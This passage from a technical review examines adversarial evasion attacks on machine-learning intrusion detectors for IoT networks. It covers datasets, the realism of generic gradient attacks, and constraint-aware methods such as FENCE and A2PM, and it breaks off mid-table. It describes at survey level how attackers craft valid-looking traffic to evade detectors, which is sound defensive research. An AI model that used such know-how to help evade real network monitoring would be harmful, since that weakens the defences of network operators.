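On the Pi Zero, the flow exporter CICFlowMeter took 664 ms to compute the features of a 30-packet flow, 26 times as long as the random forest took to classify it, so a lighter model would barely shorten the total. This was one exporter on one board, and a leaner exporter might be much faster. The comparison also favors *A-THENA*'s own network, because that network's end-to-end time equals its classification time and so seems to leave out packet preparation.

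The table also weakens the usual argument for tree ensembles, which is that they are lightweight. With the features already computed, a small neural network took 1.5 ms on the same board, much less than the random forest. Trees did use less power in *PoHAR* (2026), which recognises human activities from pollution sensors. Tree models drew 272 to 274 milliwatts on an ESP32, while a small neural network drew 308, about 13% more. Resource use also depends on traffic. *Evaluating Machine Learning-Driven Intrusion Detection Systems in IoT* (2025) compared seven detectors at a gateway and found that processor use and energy consumption fell for all of them during password guessing and port scans.

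Accuracy is a better reason to choose tree-based models. In *A-THENA*'s comparison, the random forest was the most accurate of seven conventional models on all three IoT datasets. Vitorino and colleagues chose tree-based models for their 2023 tests of IoT detectors because these had performed well in earlier evaluations.

Nor do weak devices always need a gateway to do the work. *Empowering IoT Security* (2026) describes an intrusion detector that runs on an ESP32 itself. But a small device or a busy gateway has less room for a large model, or for a second model that checks inputs for tampering. (The second model may be cheap. Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS*, measured 2.5–3% processor use for theirs, but in a simulation on sensor and vehicle-charging data.)

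Small models often store numbers in 8 bits, as the networks on the ESP32-C6 and the Siemens gateway do. As with 8-bit images, this rounding would barely disturb an attack, because the levels on an input scaled from 0 to 1 are about 0.004 apart, well below Raj and colleagues' smallest budget of 0.01.

Weak hardware also limits the attacker, because a hijacked device keeps its slow processor and link. Nawasra and Abualkibash give 45 kilobits per second for LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio technology, so no flow on such a link can exceed about 5,600 bytes per second. The altered row in the previous section's worked example had a listed rate of 7,500 bytes per second, so a rule based on link capacity would reject it without comparing bytes with duration. A botnet can make up for slow devices by using thousands of them, but each device's flows still can't exceed the capacity of its link.

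### Devices with one job

A laptop may contact almost any server, but a smart light bulb has little reason to contact more than one. Lear and colleagues used this difference in an internet standard, RFC 8520. Under the standard, a manufacturer publishes a manufacturer usage description (MUD), a file that lists the communications a device needs.

1. The device gives the local network a web address for its file.
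2. A management program on the network fetches the file from the manufacturer's server.
3. The program turns the file into access rules for the router or switch, and the local administrator has the final word on them.

In the standard's example, a bulb is allowed to connect to only one online service, which its owner's phone app uses to reach it. The network can block all other connections. Malware on the bulb then can't contact a new server, even if its packet sizes and timing closely imitate the bulb's normal traffic.

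This should leave an attacker less room, but the MUD standard gives only an argument for it, without measurements. Lear and colleagues reason that if a device's few uses lead to few communication patterns, its manufacturer can describe them. They accept that some single-purpose devices communicate broadly, and they say that MUD alone does not suit those devices. They designed MUD mainly to protect a device from others, though it may give some protection against a device that has become a threat, which is the case that matters for botnets.

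Many detectors can't use this kind of regularity. A MUD file restricts which hosts a device contacts and over which ports, but in its basic form it doesn't limit bytes or timing, which most flow features describe. Lyon and colleagues and Vitorino and colleagues both delete the address columns before training, so their detectors can't detect that a bulb has contacted an unfamiliar server. The router's access rules may therefore still block an attack that evades the detector, and a test that submits rows directly to a model doesn't account for this.

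Regular packet sizes and timing could help defenders, mainly against attacks that need a lot of traffic, but they also give attackers a simple pattern to copy. Suppose a bulb sends a 200-byte status report every minute. If malware makes the bulb join a flood, it sends thousands of packets instead of one small message, and the change is hard to hide. But if the malware only checks in with its operator, it can copy the status reports by also sending 200 bytes every minute.

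### Many devices behind one gateway

A bulb and a camera have different normal traffic. A detector trained on their pooled flows, with the addresses removed, learns one range of normal traffic that covers both. It may therefore not flag a bulb that starts to send camera-sized flows.

Pooling also affects the perturbation budget. Suppose the bulb's flows never exceed 400 bytes while the camera's reach 4 million. With min-max scaling from zero, a budget of 0.01 allows a change of 40,000 bytes, which is small for a long video stream but 100 times the bulb's largest flow. An office network with both printers and video calls has the same problem, but a mixed IoT fleet can make it extreme.

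One remedy is to train a model for each type of device. The random forests in *A-THENA*'s tests took up 163 to 793 KB on disk, so a gateway could store 50 of them in about 40 MB. It is harder to identify each device reliably, collect enough of its normal traffic, and repeat the work when a software update changes its behaviour.

### MQTT

Many IoT devices use the messaging protocol MQTT. A device sends a message on a named topic to a central server, called the broker, which forwards it to every client subscribed to that topic. MQTT normally runs over TCP, so in a flow table an MQTT exchange looks much like any other TCP connection.

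MQTT adds its own rules. A client sets a keep-alive interval when it connects, and the broker closes the connection if it receives nothing from the client for one and a half times that long. With an interval of 60 seconds, the broker would close the connection after 90 seconds of silence, but a row describing a flow with a 100-second silence from the client could still pass every check on TCP flags, rates and packet gaps. The rule resembles the server timeout in the Slowloris example, except that here the client chooses the interval or turns the mechanism off, so an attacker who controls the device has more freedom than a fixed timeout would allow.

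Even a dataset named after MQTT may test little of this. The version of MQTT-IoT-IDS2020 in *A-THENA* contains 22,629 flows, of which 6,015 are benign and 6,440 are attempts to guess MQTT passwords. The rest are two kinds of scan and password guessing over SSH, a remote-login protocol, all of which also occur on ordinary networks. The dataset is also easy to classify. *A-THENA* classified every test flow correctly from its first packet, which the paper attributes partly to a large difference between the benign and malicious flows. That difference makes it hard to learn how well an attacker could blend in with normal MQTT traffic.

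### Energy as a feature

Some IoT data does not consist of flows. WSN-DS covers a wireless sensor network, in which small nodes form clusters. One node in each cluster serves as its head, collecting the other nodes' data and passing it to a base station. Each row of the dataset describes one node during one round of operation. The columns, listed in Alatwi's doctoral thesis *Evaluation and Detection of Adversarial Attacks in ML-based NIDS* (2024), include the node's remaining energy, the energy it consumed, its distance from the cluster head, and the messages it sent and received.

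These columns are physically linked because a node uses more energy when it transmits more or over a longer distance. An attacker who adds messages also drains the battery, which is one of the side effects that Pierazzi and colleagues call η. A generic attack doesn't enforce this link, so it can raise the message count and lower the energy figure in the same step.

A validity check would have trouble catching this. Alatwi describes the energy-consumed column as referring to the previous round, so a check would need the node's earlier row and a model of its radio. The cluster head's identity is also a problem, because Alatwi lists it among the numeric features, but a fractional identity number doesn't refer to any node.

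Energy could give the defender a signal that is hard to fake, if the detector can get a reliable reading. A simulator can record every node's energy exactly, but a gateway that monitors packets would have to rely on each node's own report, which a hijacked node could falsify. WSN-DS has a column for simulation time, so its records come from a simulator. A detector that performs well on them may depend on accurate energy readings that it would not have in a real network.

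### The four IoT datasets

Four public datasets recur in adversarial tests of IoT detectors. The table gives the class balance of the versions or samples that researchers used, which can differ greatly from that of the full dataset.

| Dataset | Origin | Age | Class balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoT-23 | 23 captures of malware attacks on real IoT devices, from the Stratosphere Research Laboratory | Captured 2018–2019 | 471,198 of 1,031,893 flows benign (46%) in the sample of Vitorino and colleagues |
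| Bot-IoT | Botnet testbed at the University of New South Wales, with some simulated devices and services | 2018 | 477 of 668,522 flows benign (0.07%) in the sample of Vitorino and colleagues |
| N-BaIoT | Benign IoT traffic and traffic from two botnets, Mirai and Gafgyt | 2018 | Nassiri et al. trained on equal numbers of benign and malicious rows |
| WSN-DS | Simulated wireless sensor network with four denial-of-service attacks | 2016 | About 91% of 374,661 records benign, according to Alatwi |

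None of the four is recent, and the Bot-IoT sample has so little benign traffic that a detector that labelled every flow malicious would be right on 99.93% of it. Vitorino and colleagues held back 30% of the flows for testing, which leaves about 143 benign flows in the test set, so each extra false alarm raises the false-alarm rate by 0.7 percentage points.

Their accuracy score also excludes benign flows, because they altered only malicious flows and did not want correct answers on benign ones to hide successful evasions. This is sensible, but when the only labels are benign and malicious, a detector that labels every flow malicious scores 100%. The team reduced this risk by choosing model settings based on an F1 score that weights both classes equally.

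Class balance may also affect the evasion rate, even though that rate counts only malicious records. Alatwi's generic attacks succeeded more often on WSN-DS than on Bot-IoT, where about 99% of the records were attacks. She suggests that the plentiful benign traffic in WSN-DS helped the attacks imitate normal behaviour. The two datasets also differ in their features, attack types and kind of network, so her experiment cannot isolate the effect of balance.

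N-BaIoT has other defects. In 2026 Nassiri et al. found that 722,725 of its 1,772,641 rows, about 41%, were exact duplicates. If copies of a row fall in both the training and test data, a model can score well by memorizing it. They also found that a single threshold on one of the 115 features, a measure of packet timing, separated benign from malicious rows with 98.9% accuracy. They removed the duplicates and that feature before running their tests.

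That 98.9% may result more from how researchers stage attacks in a laboratory than from IoT traffic being so regular that attacks stand out. The same screening found seven features above 97% in CIC-IDS2017, which does not come from an IoT network.

After one-hot encoding, 34 of the 42 columns in Vitorino and colleagues' version of IoT-23 were categorical, as were 20 of the 35 in Bot-IoT. Each of these columns can only be 0 or 1, so an attack that moves every column by 0.1 makes most of the values in an IoT-23 row invalid. The categorical columns represent ports, protocols and connection flags, which any network has.

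### How much of the research concerns the IoT?

Alatwi's 2024 thesis reviewed 112 studies of adversarial attacks on network intrusion detectors. By her count, 74% (about 83 studies) covered traditional networks, 14% (about 16) covered IoT networks, and 8% covered software-defined networks, in which a central program controls how traffic flows. She excluded studies of industrial control systems, so the review may miss some work on industrial IoT. It also predates the papers of 2025 and 2026.

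NSL-KDD was the most popular dataset, used in about a quarter of the studies. It is a 2009 revision of the 1999 dataset KDD Cup 99, and Alatwi calls it outdated and unrepresentative of modern networks. Two other common choices, CIC-IDS2017 and CTU-13, are newer but also come from traditional networks. CIC-IDS2017 covers attacks such as denial of service, password guessing and port scans. CTU-13 contains botnet traffic from 2011, which predates Mirai, one of the two botnets in N-BaIoT.

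Some papers introduce their work with smart homes and sensors and then test it on NSL-KDD. Such a test can still reveal, for example, that an attack produces rows with two protocols at once, which would be a flaw on any network. But NSL-KDD has no MQTT sessions, no Mirai infections, and no smart plugs or cameras, so the test can't measure whether those devices' narrow traffic makes evasion harder. The detector also learns what normal traffic looks like from 1990s computers, so the rate at which attacks evade it gives little guidance to someone who has to protect a building full of sensors.

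A claim about the IoT therefore needs an IoT dataset, but using one isn't enough to support the claim. Bot-IoT uses partly simulated devices, and the sample above contains almost no normal traffic. IoT-23 uses real devices, but a test that pools them and drops their addresses discards much of the information that makes a single-purpose device predictable.

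## How often do image attacks produce impossible traffic?

Few researchers who run generic attacks on intrusion detectors count how many of the altered records could occur in real traffic. In her 2024 thesis, Alatwi lists 14 earlier papers that attacked neural detectors this way without checking the results against traffic rules. She counted them herself on IoT and sensor data, and Grini and colleagues did the same in 2025 on an older dataset. Both found that most attacks produce records that break the rules most of the time. However, their rates are hard to compare, and each study's figures partly contradict one of its conclusions.

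### Alatwi's experiment

In 2021 Alatwi and Morisset asked which criteria make adversarial traffic valid and realistic. To investigate this, Alatwi later trained one neural network on WSN-DS and another on a version of Bot-IoT with about 3.6 million records. Each network sorted records into five classes, one benign and four malicious. Before any attack, the WSN-DS network mislabelled 2% of malicious records as benign, and the Bot-IoT network mislabelled 0.06%.

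She then ran ten generic attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a public software library, with its default settings. Seven of them follow the model's gradients: FGSM, the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps, PGD, DeepFool, NewtonFool, Carlini–Wagner, and the elastic-net attack, a relative of Carlini–Wagner. ZOO estimates a gradient from the scores the model returns, while Boundary and HopSkipJump need only its labels. She ran most of the attacks in both targeted and untargeted versions, and Carlini–Wagner with two measures of distance, which gave 20 configurations per dataset.

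For each configuration she recorded the evasion rate and three signs of unrealistic traffic:

- the average share of features that the attack changed
- the share of records with a value outside the recorded range, which after min-max scaling means below 0 or above 1
- the share of records that broke a category rule, meaning a value other than 0 or 1 in one of WSN-DS's three binary columns, or more than one protocol at once in Bot-IoT.

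Her Unrealism Index is the plain average of the three signs. For targeted PGD on WSN-DS, which evaded the detector with 84.59% of malicious records, it is

(92.69 + 100 + 98.79) / 3 = 97.16

In WSN-DS, the Rank column runs from 0 to 99, but targeted BIM pushed its scaled value as low as −0.3, which corresponds to an impossible rank of about −30. BIM also gave values between −0.3 and 1.1 to a yes-or-no column that records whether a sensor node asked to join a cluster.

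The table gives her results for the targeted attacks on WSN-DS, all in per cent except the index.

| Targeted attack | Evasion rate | Features changed | Records out of range | Records with non-binary values | Unrealism Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 100 | 92.69 | 0 | 98 | 63.56 |
| Boundary | 91.79 | 95.31 | 0 | 98 | 64.44 |
| Elastic net | 85.02 | 50.06 | 0 | 42.59 | 30.88 |
| PGD and BIM (identical results) | 84.59 | 92.69 | 100 | 98.79 | 97.16 |
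| Carlini–Wagner, L2 | 36.36 | 44.94 | 0 | 34.36 | 26.43 |
| FGSM | 12.51 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Carlini–Wagner, L∞ | 2 | 98.5 | 0 | 97.92 | 65.47 |
| ZOO | 1.41 | 1.81 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 1 |

The PGD and BIM results match to the second decimal in every column, on both datasets and in both versions. Alatwi attributes this to the methods' similarity. But PGD normally differs from BIM by starting from a random point, so the match suggests that the default settings made them the same attack, and it is safer to count them as one.

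Alatwi attributes the lower evasion rates on Bot-IoT to the protocol columns as well as class balance. She argues that switching on several protocols at once corrupts a record so badly that the detector catches it easily. Her results give this little support, since targeted PGD switched on several protocols in 93.73% of Bot-IoT records and still evaded the detector with 45.43% of them.

### Are the most effective attacks the least realistic?

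Alatwi concludes that the attacks with the highest evasion rates also produced the highest percentages of unrealistic examples, and that the more realistic attacks performed worst. Her averages over the two datasets provide a direct test of this conclusion.

| Targeted attack | Average evasion rate | Average Unrealism Index |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 73.34% | 31.01 |
| PGD and BIM | 65.01% | 94.81 |
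| HopSkipJump | 61.66% | 44.22 |
| Boundary | 56.09% | 44.56 |
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 | 18.63% | 19.02 |
| FGSM | 8.18% | 100 |
| Carlini–Wagner, L∞ | 1.03% | 66.70 |
| ZOO | 0.71% | 0.69 |

The most effective attack, the elastic net, has one of the lower scores for unrealism. FGSM has the highest possible score but evades the detector with only 8% of records. Across all targeted and untargeted configurations, with the PGD and BIM duplicates counted once, the rank correlation between evasion and the unrealism score is about 0.17, where 1 would mean that the two orderings agree perfectly and 0 that they are unrelated. The claim fits PGD and ZOO, but ZOO looks realistic mainly because it changed fewer than 2% of the features. It also evaded the detector slightly less often than unaltered traffic did.

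The index is part of the problem because it averages broken category rules with the number of features changed. A record that breaks a category rule is impossible, but one with many changed features may not be, since real changes to traffic usually move several columns at once. On WSN-DS, 98% of HopSkipJump's records contained a fractional flag, yet its index was 63.56, which could be misread as meaning that about a third of the records were acceptable.

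The score also depends heavily on clipping. PGD's finished WSN-DS records contain values outside 0 to 1, so they had not been clipped. Clipping them would bring the out-of-range count to zero and the index to 63.83 or less, about the same as HopSkipJump's. The large gap in "realism" between the two attacks therefore comes from this one step, though clipping might also change PGD's evasion rate.

A defender needs to know how many records both evaded the detector and passed the checks. Alatwi reports evasion and violations separately, but both are shares of the same malicious records, so we can calculate limits on the overlap. With the elastic net on WSN-DS, 85.02% of records evaded the detector, 42.59% had a non-binary value and none was out of range. At least 85.02 − 42.59 = 42.43% must have evaded the detector without breaking either rule. On Bot-IoT, the same subtraction gives at least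 18.16%.

The other strong attacks leave almost no valid evasions. Every PGD record on WSN-DS was out of range, so none of its 84.59% evasion rate came from valid traffic. HopSkipJump leaves 2%, exactly the share that the network had missed before any attack, so it may have produced no valid evasions of its own. For the L2 version of Carlini–Wagner, the violation rate equals the evasion rate minus the share missed beforehand, on both WSN-DS (36.36 − 2 = 34.36) and Bot-IoT (0.89 − 0.06 = 0.83). This is what we would expect if every new evasion broke a category rule, although matching totals don't prove that the same records are involved.

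So Alatwi's conclusion holds up well if narrowed to the claim that most of the high evasion rates in her experiment came from records that could not exist. The elastic net is an important exception because, like the other attacks, it used no information about traffic rules.

Even the 42% is only the share of records that passed two lenient checks. The index doesn't test whether a sensor node's energy use fits the number of messages it sent. Bot-IoT has columns for a minimum and a maximum, and a record whose minimum exceeded its maximum would still pass.

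### Is the elastic-net attack black-box?

Alatwi lists the elastic net among the black-box attacks and reports, as a striking result, that black-box attacks outperformed white-box ones, with the elastic net the best of all. The classification is wrong. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, introduced the attack as a search for the x that will

minimise c · f(x, t) + β‖x − x₀‖₁ + ‖x − x₀‖₂², with every value of x between 0 and 1

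Here x₀ is the original input, t is the label the attacker wants and f is the same penalty as in Carlini–Wagner. The other two terms measure the size of the change, the first as the sum of the absolute changes (the L1 distance) and the second as the squared L2 distance. The constants c and β set the balance among the three terms. When β is zero, the attack reduces to the L2 version of Carlini–Wagner. Each step of the search uses the gradient of f, computed from the target network itself. IBM's public code for the method, *EAD-Attack*, describes it as white-box.

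Moving the elastic net to the white-box group removes most of the surprising gap between the two groups. In the original table, the targeted black-box attacks average 48.0% evasion and the targeted white-box attacks 31.6%. After the correction, the averages are 39.5% and 38.5%. If PGD and BIM count as one attack, the white-box average is 33.2%. An attacker without access to the detector could use the elastic net by transfer from a substitute model, but the same is true of FGSM or PGD.

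The attack's formula keeps every value between 0 and 1, which explains why Alatwi found no out-of-range values. Its L1 term favours changes concentrated in a few inputs over small changes to all of them. This is probably why the attack left the binary columns unchanged in more than half of the WSN-DS records, although on average it still changed half of the features. Alatwi similarly attributes the attack's high evasion rate to altering records as little as possible.

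### Grini and colleagues' filter

Grini and colleagues present their work as a study of IoT networks, but they used NSL-KDD, a dataset with no IoT traffic. They trained a neural network on it and altered only the malicious records, using seven attacks: FGSM, PGD, BIM, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner, JSMA and ZOO. They then used a filter to separate valid results from invalid ones. The published version of the filter covers the TCP case and has four steps.

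1. It converts the binary columns and the protocol columns to whole numbers.
2. It looks for records whose TCP column now holds 1, and requires 0 in the UDP and ICMP columns.
3. It requires every binary column to hold 0 or 1.
4. It requires at least one service that runs over TCP, and at least one connection flag that TCP allows.

The last step is looser than the rule in the paper's text, which allows exactly one category of each kind. A record with two services at once would pass the published filter. The filter also has no rule that links quantities and no limits on individual ones, so it would accept a negative duration or half a packet. In practice, the "numerical dependencies" that the paper says it will enforce mostly cover binary columns.

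By this standard, up to 80.3% of the examples were invalid. Carlini–Wagner had the lowest invalid rate. The paper calls JSMA the most practical attack because it changes few features, and calls PGD, FGSM and BIM less suitable because they change every feature.

The study's headline invalid rate, 80.3%, comes from attacks on the simplest network tested. The rate was 100% when the team used PGD, FGSM, BIM and DeepFool to generate examples against a convolutional network. The team takes this as a sign that more complex models are more robust, but the result doesn't show that. None of the four attacks took the rules for valid traffic into account, and one that did might still find valid records that fool the convolutional network.

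### What filtering did to the attacks

After the filter removed the invalid examples, attack severity, the team's score for an attack's success, fell by between 52.49% and 99.84% for most attacks. Grini and colleagues also tested how well examples made on the simple network transferred to seven other classifiers. These included a support vector machine, which separates classes with a single boundary, and k-nearest neighbours, which labels a record by comparing it with the most similar training records. The table shows some of the severity scores.

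| Classifier | Attack | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | PGD | 53.80 | 1.70 |
| Convolutional network | PGD | 54.38 | 0.16 |
| Random forest | DeepFool | 48.45 | 4.27 |
| Random forest | Carlini–Wagner | 39.20 | 31.39 |
| k-nearest neighbours | JSMA | 35.39 | 44.13 |

When examples were restricted to valid inputs, severity fell in 41 of the 42 combinations of classifier and attack and rose only for k-nearest neighbours under JSMA. The paper's conclusion that this restriction "often amplifies" the examples' impact contradicts these results. It also contradicts the paper's abstract, which argues that invalid examples make detectors look more vulnerable than they are.

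Discarding examples can't increase the number that succeed, so the single rise in severity implies that the score after filtering is a share of the surviving examples, unless converting values to whole numbers changed some classifications. Either way, the scores before and after filtering describe different sets of records, and the fall in severity combines several effects. The filter discards some successful examples and partly reverses the attack's changes to others by converting columns to whole numbers. It is also more likely to keep records that the attack barely altered, which are less likely to fool a detector.

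After filtering, the support vector machine scores 1.70 under DeepFool, PGD and BIM, and a decision tree scores 2.35 under the same three attacks. Different attacks are unlikely to do equal damage by chance. The filter may have left mostly the same few records in each case, with little of the attack remaining in them.

After filtering, Carlini–Wagner kept much more of its strength against the older kinds of model. It still scored between 23 and 31 against the support vector machine, decision tree, random forest and k-nearest neighbours, compared with less than 2 against the three deep networks. Filtering therefore does not make generic attacks harmless against the tree-based detectors common in IoT research.

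The overall fall is convincing evidence that unfiltered tests exaggerate what these attacks can do. It is weaker evidence about how robust the detectors are, because the attacks were not designed to produce valid traffic, and attacks that were could do better.

### Why the rates differ

"Invalid" means something different in each study. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) distinguishes three standards: whether a record satisfies declared rules, whether it is consistent with observed data, and whether someone could reconstruct the raw events behind it. Alatwi's category checks fall under the first standard, and her range check falls under the second because its limits come from the dataset. The filter by Grini and colleagues applies declared rules, some of them based on observed data. Neither study tries to reconstruct packets.

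How a study rounds its numbers can matter as much as which rules it picks. After an FGSM step of 0.1, the invented TCP flow from earlier has 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 in its protocol columns, with 10,000 bytes, 3 seconds and 5,000 bytes per second.

| Check | Verdict on the altered flow |
|---|---|
| All scaled values lie between 0 and 1 | Valid |
| Only one protocol applies, with no rounding | Invalid, because all three columns are above zero |
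| Only one protocol applies, after rounding to the nearest whole number | Valid, because the columns become 1, 0 and 0 |
| Only one protocol applies, after dropping the decimals | Invalid, because the columns become 0, 0 and 0 |
| Bytes equal rate times duration | Invalid under any treatment of the protocol columns |

Alatwi checked the values as the attacks left them, so a flag of 0.98 counted as a violation. Grini and colleagues converted the columns to integers before checking them, which can correct small errors. Their text describes rounding to the nearest whole number, but the published filter "casts" values to integers, which drops the decimals in most programming languages. A TCP column at 0.9 would then become 0, and the filter would reject the record. The same attack could have a low or a very high invalid rate, depending on which version the team ran.

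A study that tests mostly FGSM, PGD and BIM will also report more invalid traffic than one that concentrates on attacks that make sparse changes. FGSM changes nearly every column, so it almost always breaks a rule that concerns any of them, while JSMA and the elastic net leave many columns unchanged. In 2022 experiments by Dyrmishi and colleagues, for example, PGD produced no valid examples.

An attack can also have a low invalid rate because it failed. On Bot-IoT, only 0.83% of the records from the targeted L2 version of Carlini–Wagner had more than one protocol, but only 0.89% evaded the detector. Calculating the rate over successful examples alone would avoid this problem and make studies easier to compare.

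A weak attack can make a model look safe, just as it can make its own output look realistic. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026), XGBoost kept an average accuracy of 0.98 under ZOO across the budgets tested on a dataset of phishing web addresses, because a tree ensemble's flat output gave ZOO almost no gradient to estimate. Under Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help, the average was about 0.36.

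An attack on a real network must pass these checks, but passing them is far from sufficient. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, clipped, rounded and reordered altered flows and found that 74–93% still broke an identity between features. His perturbation attacks could change only 42 of 82 features and never changed the protocol fields. Such flows would score at most about 17 on Alatwi's index, lower than almost all the attacks she tested.

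### Generic attacks in 2026

Researchers still use generic attacks, including on IoT data, without checking whether the resulting traffic is valid. Recent papers differ mainly in how openly they report skipping this check.

Raj and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks on IoT flows may produce traffic that no network could carry, and they leave traffic rules to future work. They defend the tests by arguing that their budgets amount to modest changes in packet timing, sizes or counts, which an attacker could plausibly make. This defence is only partly convincing, because the attacks also alter columns such as the protocol, where no small change exists. Raj and colleagues describe the smallest budget, 0.01, as 1% of a feature's range, but they scaled the features by standard deviation, so it is 1% of a standard deviation. In their most dramatic result, a random forest lost 73 percentage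 points of accuracy at this budget. They don't report how many of the altered records were valid, so we can't tell how much of that loss a real attacker could cause.

Rajhans and Khawarev tested tree ensembles on data that included NF-ToN-IoT, a set of IoT flow records. They state that none of their attacks ensures that features stay valid, and that some of the altered records could not come from any real flow. Nassiri et al. limit their claims about botnet traffic in a similar way.

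Work on defences also tends to overlook whether the attack traffic is valid. The attack model in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) gives the attacker full access to the detector and limits the changes only by an L∞ budget, as for an image. *AMDS* (2026), which proposes a multi-stage defence, screens its attacks for a success rate above 50% but not for validity. Given how Alatwi's strongest attacks behaved, this screening could easily favour impossible records.

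Keeping values in range does more to prevent impossible traffic in some networks than in others. *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (2026) applies FGSM, BIM and PGD to the messages that components inside a vehicle exchange. The attacks alter the bytes of the message itself. Bytes are much more like pixels than flow statistics are, so a message can contain any value that is in range. The paper still warns that the altered messages may not keep their original meaning.

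Other work from the same year treats validity as a requirement. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) studies universal perturbations, each a single change meant to work on many records. It criticises two earlier papers on the subject for ignoring protocol rules, valid ranges and the arithmetic links between features, and credits a third with grouping related features so that they stay consistent. Zaro went further and repeated his experiment while enforcing the identities between features.

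These papers are too small and unsystematic a sample for estimating what share of current research skips the checks. They do show that the practice continued throughout 2026, years after researchers had documented the problem, and that a reader can't assume from a paper's date, or from "IoT" in its title, that its attack traffic is valid.

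## How have researchers tried to fit attacks to IoT deployments?

A realistic test of an IoT detector must use network traffic that could exist, change only what an attacker controls, and assume only what an attacker could know. Researchers have focused mostly on the first requirement. Several methods now build the rules for valid traffic into the attack, so that it searches only for traffic that follows them.

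### Filtering and repairing

The simplest approach is to run a generic attack and discard the rows that break a rule, as Grini and colleagues did, but this doesn't look for valid traffic that the attack missed.

Another approach is to correct the values after each change. PGD already does this when it moves an input back inside its budget, so researchers can add traffic rules at the same point. Rounding and clipping are easy, but links between columns are harder to maintain because one repair can undo another. Suppose an attack changes the invented TCP flow to 4 seconds and 15,000 bytes, and a repair sets the rate to the correct 3,750 bytes per second. If the next repair cuts the duration to 3 seconds, the longest on record for that class of attack, the rate should be 5,000 bytes per second and the row is wrong again. The program therefore has to repair columns that depend on others last.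 It also needs a rule for every link, since clipping, rounding and reordering left most of Zaro's flows invalid.

Researchers also have to choose packet-size limits that suit the network. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021) gives 64 kilobytes as the largest possible TCP packet, while *FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) caps packets at 1,500 bytes. Both figures are defensible, since 64 kilobytes is the protocol's maximum and 1,500 bytes is the usual limit on Ethernet. But some low-power radio links carry little more than a hundred bytes at a time, so a packet of normal size on an office network can be too large for a sensor to send.

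### Updating linked features together

FENCE handles the links during the search. Chernikova and Oprea group columns into families whose members have to change together. One column represents each family, and whenever the attack changes it, the program recalculates the others. It supports these kinds of rule:

| Rule | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | a ≤ x ≤ b | Duration stays within recorded limits |
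| Ratio | a·y ≤ x ≤ b·y | Bytes sent are at most 1,500 times packets sent |
| One category | every xᵢ is 0 or 1, and they add up to 1 | One protocol per flow |
| Order | minimum ≤ average ≤ maximum | Packets per connection |
| Fixed sum | w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … = constant | Shares of a total add up to 1 |
| Quotient | xᵢ = xⱼ / xₖ | Rate equals bytes divided by duration |

The quotient rule would have prevented the false rate in the earlier worked example. FENCE also ties duration to the number of packets, because Zeek, the exporter, closes connections that stay idle too long.

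Chernikova and Oprea define a row as feasible if some raw data would produce it, which is also what "realisable" means. The program checks only the rules on its list, so it can guarantee feasibility only if the list is complete. Some limits, including those on duration, come from the training data and may exclude traffic that a real network could carry.

They tested FENCE on CTU-13, the 2011 university traffic mentioned earlier, using three captures of one botnet. One neural network judged single connections and had an F1 score of only 0.70. The attack fooled it every time at an L2 distance of 2, but random changes of random size also succeeded 73% of the time at that distance, so much of the result reflects a weak detector. A second network judged totals for each port over one minute and reached an F1 score of 0.97. FENCE succeeded against it 99% of the time at a distance of 16, and random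 changes did poorly. This is much better evidence that the search itself works. (The two distances aren't comparable, because the networks use different columns.)

FENCE follows gradients, so it can't attack a random forest directly. It also had no IoT traffic in these tests.

### A2PM learns its rules from recorded attacks

Writing rules by hand takes expertise, and it is easy to leave some out. DoSBoundary, one of the methods in the 2023 survey by Vitorino and colleagues, needs an expert to configure the permitted changes to every feature. In *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns*, Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça (2022) proposed A2PM, which instead learns most of its limits from recorded traffic and keeps a separate set for each class of attack.

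The paper distinguishes two levels of constraint, domain and class-specific, which the later survey calls validity and coherence. At either level, a constraint can limit a column's values independently or make them depend on the values in other columns.

A2PM learns two kinds of pattern.

- An interval pattern records the lowest and highest values of a numerical column within a class. It keeps changed values inside that range, and keeps them whole where the column holds counts.
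- A combination pattern records which categories occur together within a class. It replaces a whole combination with another recorded one, and the user can lock columns that must not change.

For example, if the recorded floods pair a certain connection state with only one set of TCP flags, A2PM changes both columns or neither. The user can also run several patterns in sequence, so that a later change stays consistent with an earlier one.

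The ranges can follow new data as it arrives. With a weight k between 0 and 1, the update for the lower limit is

new minimum = k × old minimum + (1 − k) × minimum of the latest batch

and the upper limit works the same way. If k is 0.5, a range of 10 to 100 bytes followed by a batch of 20 to 60 bytes becomes 15 to 80. This lets the range adapt, but it now excludes the 10-byte and 100-byte flows that the program has already seen in real traffic.

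For IoT-23, the team kept the port, protocol and service (the application protocol) fixed and let other categorical features change only to recorded combinations. They did not alter benign flows. A2PM uses only the detector's labels, not its gradients, so it can attack random forests as well as neural networks.

### The comparison on IoT-23

The team then compared A2PM with JSMA and with OnePixel, an image attack that changes a single input. These looked like the best existing alternatives because they change few columns and so leave most of the links between columns intact. Both are among the five methods that the 2023 survey rates as potentially able to respect a network's constraints.

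The comparison used one randomly chosen flow from a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many devices flood a target at once. In the dataset, the code OTH means an incomplete connection, S0 means a connection attempt, and S3 means an established connection that one side has tried to close.

| Column | Original | A2PM | JSMA | OnePixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection state | OTH | S0 | OTH and S3 | OTH and S3 |
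| Connection history | Bad checksum | SYN flag, which opens a connection | unchanged | unchanged |
| Protocol | TCP | unchanged | TCP and ICMP | unchanged |

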